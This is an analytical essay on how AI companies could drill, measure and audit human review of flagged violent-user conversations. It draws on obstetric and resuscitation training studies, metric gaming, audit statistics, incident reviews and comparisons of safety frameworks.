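The best-studied example is PROMPT, a course in which midwives, obstetricians and anaesthetists rehearse maternity emergencies together. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of it. When a baby's shoulder sticks during birth, the delivery can damage nerves in the arm. After the course began in Bristol, the rate of this injury in such births fell from 9.3% to 2.3%.

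That result compares one hospital with its own past. A trial in which 12 Scottish maternity units introduced the course in a randomised order found no benefit, and the share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth rose from 1.32% to 1.59%. Papageorgiou and colleagues, who use the course at their own hospital, conclude that it works if hospitals use the authentic materials and repeat it every year. They may be right, but with that condition supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation. Papageorgiou and colleagues also cite a Cochrane review of 11 trials of emergency training, which found low-certainty evidence that the training may make little or no difference to survival.

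In one of the smaller studies in their review, 19 teams handled simulated emergencies. Members' knowledge did not predict how quickly a team gave the right drug, but teams were faster when somebody said out loud early on that this was an emergency. A misuse drill should therefore record when the reviewer first states the level of the case to a colleague.

Drill results can also show which teams need help. According to *Association between cardiopulmonary resuscitation audit results with in-situ simulation*, hospital units that scored higher in drills did better in real cardiac arrests, but units that failed their drills showed no improvement. Good units may do well at both for reasons unrelated to the drills. A team that keeps failing probably needs more people or better software rather than another drill.

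Evidence from cybersecurity is thinner. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an incident, from functional ones, in which they do their actual jobs in a simulated incident. IBM's 2023 survey of data breaches found that they cost about $1.5 million less at organisations that did a lot of response planning and testing than at those that did little. Organisations that prepare this much probably do many other things well too, so the exercises may not explain the difference. A tabletop exercise can show, with little effort, that two managers each think the other decides about referrals, but it can't show that a pager fails to sound.

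### How quickly skill fades

Three months after a course in basic life support, only about 11% of laypeople passed the test again, according to *Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator*, although on average they performed 13 to 14 of the 17 skills adequately. Average drill scores could similarly make an AI company's unprepared responders look nearly ready, so the company should report how many completed every critical step.

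Short, frequent practice seems to slow the loss of skills. Moll, Riessen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training*, randomly assigned 35 German ambulance staff to either a 10-to-15-minute scenario every four weeks or a single full day of training. A year later, the frequent-practice group scored 4.7 out of 5 on handling a simulated cardiac arrest, and the single-day group scored 4.2. The gap was widest in leadership, communication and other non-technical skills (4.8 against 3.9). But the test used the same scenario that the frequent-practice group had been practising, so familiarity with the test may explain part of the gap.

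Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and found that spaced practice generally preserved skill better than a single session, though several of the studies had a moderate risk of bias. The ideal interval is unclear. Monthly practice maintained performance for a year in one trial, and *GENESISS 2* describes another study in which short sessions every three months were enough to make staff begin treatment sooner.

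Resuscitation training is an imperfect model for AI companies, because resuscitation is partly a physical skill and reviewers already read worrying conversations every day. The skills most likely to fade at an AI company are those used rarely, such as saving evidence in a form that a court will accept or finding the right police force abroad. Practicing one of these for fifteen minutes a month would take each person three hours a year. The drills should vary so that staff don't simply memorize them.

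### Six measures and how people game them

A drill shows what a team can do on one occasion. To learn how the team performs the rest of the time, a company needs a few measures from real cases, though staff can improve every one of these measures without making anyone safer.

| Measure | What to count | How to game it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from flag to human eyes | Minutes until a reviewer opens the conversation | Open everything at once and read it later | Record reading time as well, and report the slowest 5% |
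| Time to decision | Minutes from the flag to a written decision | Close hard cases quickly, or call "monitoring" a decision | Reread a sample of the fastest closures |
| Share of pages that needed action | Pages that led to containment, specialist review or a referral, divided by all pages | Page only for obvious cases, or pause accounts needlessly | Also count cases that should have led to a page and did not |
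| Disagreement between reviewers | Share of cases that two people rate differently | Show the second reviewer the first rating | Hide it, and choose the cases at random |
| Missed handoff items | Essential facts missing or wrong in each note | Fill the boxes with stock phrases | Have someone who knows the case check the note |
| Outcomes learned from police | What the police found after each referral | Refer only certain cases, or count every arrest as a success | Publish the unknowns, and record what the police found as well as what they did |

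A time limit can change behaviour. After the government told emergency departments in England to deal with nearly all patients within four hours, Suzanne Mason and colleagues (2012) found that a growing share of patients left in the last 20 minutes before the limit. Some of those patients will have benefited from the push, but others may have left when they did only because of the limit, not for any medical reason.

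The positive predictive value of pages (the share that needed action) should not be close to 100%, because a team that never wakes anyone unnecessarily is almost certainly leaving some real emergencies until morning.

The rate at which reviewers disagree is hard to interpret when nearly every flag is harmless. Two reviewers who each escalate a random 1% of flags, without reading them, will agree about 98% of the time, because they both dismiss almost everything. A company should therefore measure disagreement separately for the flags that at least one reviewer wanted to escalate.

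Police outcomes are the most valuable measure and the hardest to get. An arrest is weak evidence that the user was dangerous, because in places such as Florida the message itself can be the crime. Whether officers found a weapon, a plan or a frightened target is more useful. Someone should ask the police at set times, such as 30 and 90 days after the referral, since officers have little reason to call back.

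### Auditing the flags that reviewers dismissed

None of these measures reveals cases where a reviewer quickly dismissed a flag on a dangerous user. Teams can look for these cases by having fresh reviewers reread a random sample of dismissed flags.

Suppose reviewers reread 2,000 dismissed flags and find no dangerous case, but the true rate is still above zero. If a share *p* of all dismissed flags is dangerous, the chance of finding none in 2,000 is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 2,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would produce a sample with no dangerous cases less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is about 3 in 2,000. This is the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/*n* when a sample of *n* contains no cases.

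A company that dismisses 1,000 flags a day could therefore be missing up to 1.5 dangerous cases a day, or about 550 a year, even if its audit finds no errors.

At the invented company in the section on thresholds, reviewers dismiss about 950 flags a day, of which about 0.9 are dangerous. A sample of 2,000 dismissed flags would contain 1.9 dangerous cases on average, but about one sample in seven would contain none. The audit would then look clean even though reviewers were dismissing nearly one dangerous case a day.

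At six minutes a flag, the audit takes 200 hours. To bring the upper bound down to one missed case a week, the company would have to reread 21,000 flags without finding a missed case. That would take 2,100 hours, more than a year of one person's work.

Concentrating on the dismissed flags with the highest scores finds more mistakes per hour, and those mistakes are good training material, but it loosens the upper bound on missed cases. If the top tenth of dismissals gets 1,000 of the rereadings and the other nine-tenths get the remaining 1,000, an audit that finds no mistakes is still consistent with up to 2.7 missed cases a day, almost all of them among the low-scoring flags. A company that wants both the training material and the tighter bound has to run two audits and report them separately.

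The calculation also assumes that the second reader recognises every dangerous case. If auditors miss half of them, the bound doubles to 3 a day. Planting realistic fake cases in the queue tests this assumption, but the rule of three applies here too. A reviewer who catches all 30 planted cases could still be missing about 10%. The planted cases also cover only the dangers their writers have thought of. The audit can't find users whom the software never flagged. Reading conversations at random would almost never find them either, because only about one in 10 million of the invented company's conversations is a dangerous one that the software missed.

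### Reviewing a case that went wrong

When an audit or a news story reveals a missed case, the company has to find out why it was missed. It should also investigate near misses, such as an unanswered page about a threat that proved empty. Hospitals and airlines usually hold no-blame reviews, in which staff can describe their mistakes without fear of punishment and investigators look for causes in the system.

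People learn from discussing what happened. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples and found that teams and individuals who held a debriefing performed about 25% better than those who did not. That research covers short discussions soon after a task, and the evidence for long formal investigations is weaker.

One complaint about incident reviews is that they recommend weak remedies. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 hospital investigations in the Australian state of Victoria, and judged 8% strong and 48% weak. Weak remedies, such as training and reminders, rely on people remembering to do better, while strong ones change the equipment or the process to make the mistake harder. If a reviewer closed a case without searching for a second account, a weak remedy would be an email asking everyone to search, and a strong one would be software that keeps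 the case open until the search has run.

The other complaint is that hospitals don't carry out what they recommend. *Implementation of an in situ simulation-based training* reports that hospitals in Lyon, France, found two main obstacles in their reviews of deaths and complications. The lessons did not spread, and staff often failed to put corrective measures into effect, mostly because nobody was responsible for them. The paper sets out a randomised trial of one remedy, turning reviewed cases into drills. An AI company could easily do the same and give each recommendation an owner and a deadline.

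No-blame review suits a tired reviewer who overlooked a message better than a senior manager who knowingly overruled an investigator to protect the company's reputation. It can spare the reviewer punishment and still record who made each decision and what they knew.

### Hindsight and lawsuits

Warnings look obvious once people know that an attack happened. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient came to harm, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings of appropriate care was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

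The same thing will happen when the public reads the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, which the court has ordered released. Readers will already know about the eight deaths, but reviewers in June 2025 saw the account among others, and most of those users presumably never hurt anyone.

A company can reduce this bias by testing the decision blind. It removes identifying details and anything added after the decision from the missed case's file, then mixes that file with perhaps 19 similar dismissed ones. Five trained readers from outside the team then say which files they would refer. If most of them pick the missed case and few others, the original reviewers probably made a mistake. If they also pick ten harmless ones, the decision was harder than it looks now. If nobody picks the missed case, the company should examine its criteria before it blames its reviewers. The test won't work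 for a case as famous as Tumbler Ridge unless the readers don't know about it.

Lawsuits make honest reviews harder. A document in which staff write "we should have called the police" could help a plaintiff, so lawyers have good reason to discourage it. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports, based on interviews, that lawyers who direct the response to a data breach often tell investigators not to put their recommendations, or even a final report, in writing. This avoids creating evidence, but the company also loses the lessons. OpenAI's lawyers in the Tumbler Ridge cases have presumably also considered what its staff write down.

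Under a 2005 US federal law, the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for approved safety organisations generally can't be used against them in court, though patients' records still can. AI companies have no equivalent protection. Lawmakers could protect their analyses in the same way, but not the facts of who decided what and when, which victims' families need. Until then, a company can at least keep its written record of each decision separate from the later discussion of what went wrong.

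### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can currently see little of this. The main promised source of further information is OpenAI's half-yearly Community Safety Report, in which the company says it will explain how it detects and responds to violence and give anonymised examples. Rijo points out that OpenAI has promised to share "meaningful findings" and will itself decide which findings are meaningful. It has not promised to publish the number of bans, the number of chats it ends automatically or the error rate of its age prediction.

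An audit of dismissed flags would be a good test of the report. If OpenAI published the size of a random sample, the number of dangerous cases in it and the total number of flags dismissed in the period, readers could calculate an upper bound on the number of dangerous cases dismissed. These figures would not help an attacker or expose a user.

Outsiders can also run drills. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit, tested ChatGPT with simulated child accounts and reported that OpenAI failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a child seemed to be in crisis, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The group campaigns on this issue and is helping Oregon with its lawsuit against OpenAI. Such a test can show that no alert arrived, but not whether the software missed the conversation or a reviewer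 read it and decided against an alert.

The third source is the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. One criterion covered escalation and incident procedures:

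| Company | Score for escalation and incident procedures |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 75% |
| Anthropic, G42, xAI | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Cohere | 10% or less |

NVIDIA received its mark for committing to "regular safety drills" that test its emergency plans. xAI described its responses in more detail than most, but left every step to its own discretion.

These scores are weak evidence of how well any company would handle a threat of violence at night. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written commitments, not what staff do, so NVIDIA would keep its 75% even if it never held a drill. The frameworks also deal mainly with dangerous model capabilities, and a company may have a good protocol for violent users that it describes elsewhere or keeps private. The scores date from December 2025, and companies revise their frameworks often.

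A low mark may even be legally safer. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI company breaks its own framework. A company that promises quarterly drills can therefore be fined for skipping one, which gives companies an incentive to avoid specific promises. Regulators could remove that incentive by requiring every company to hold drills and report the results.
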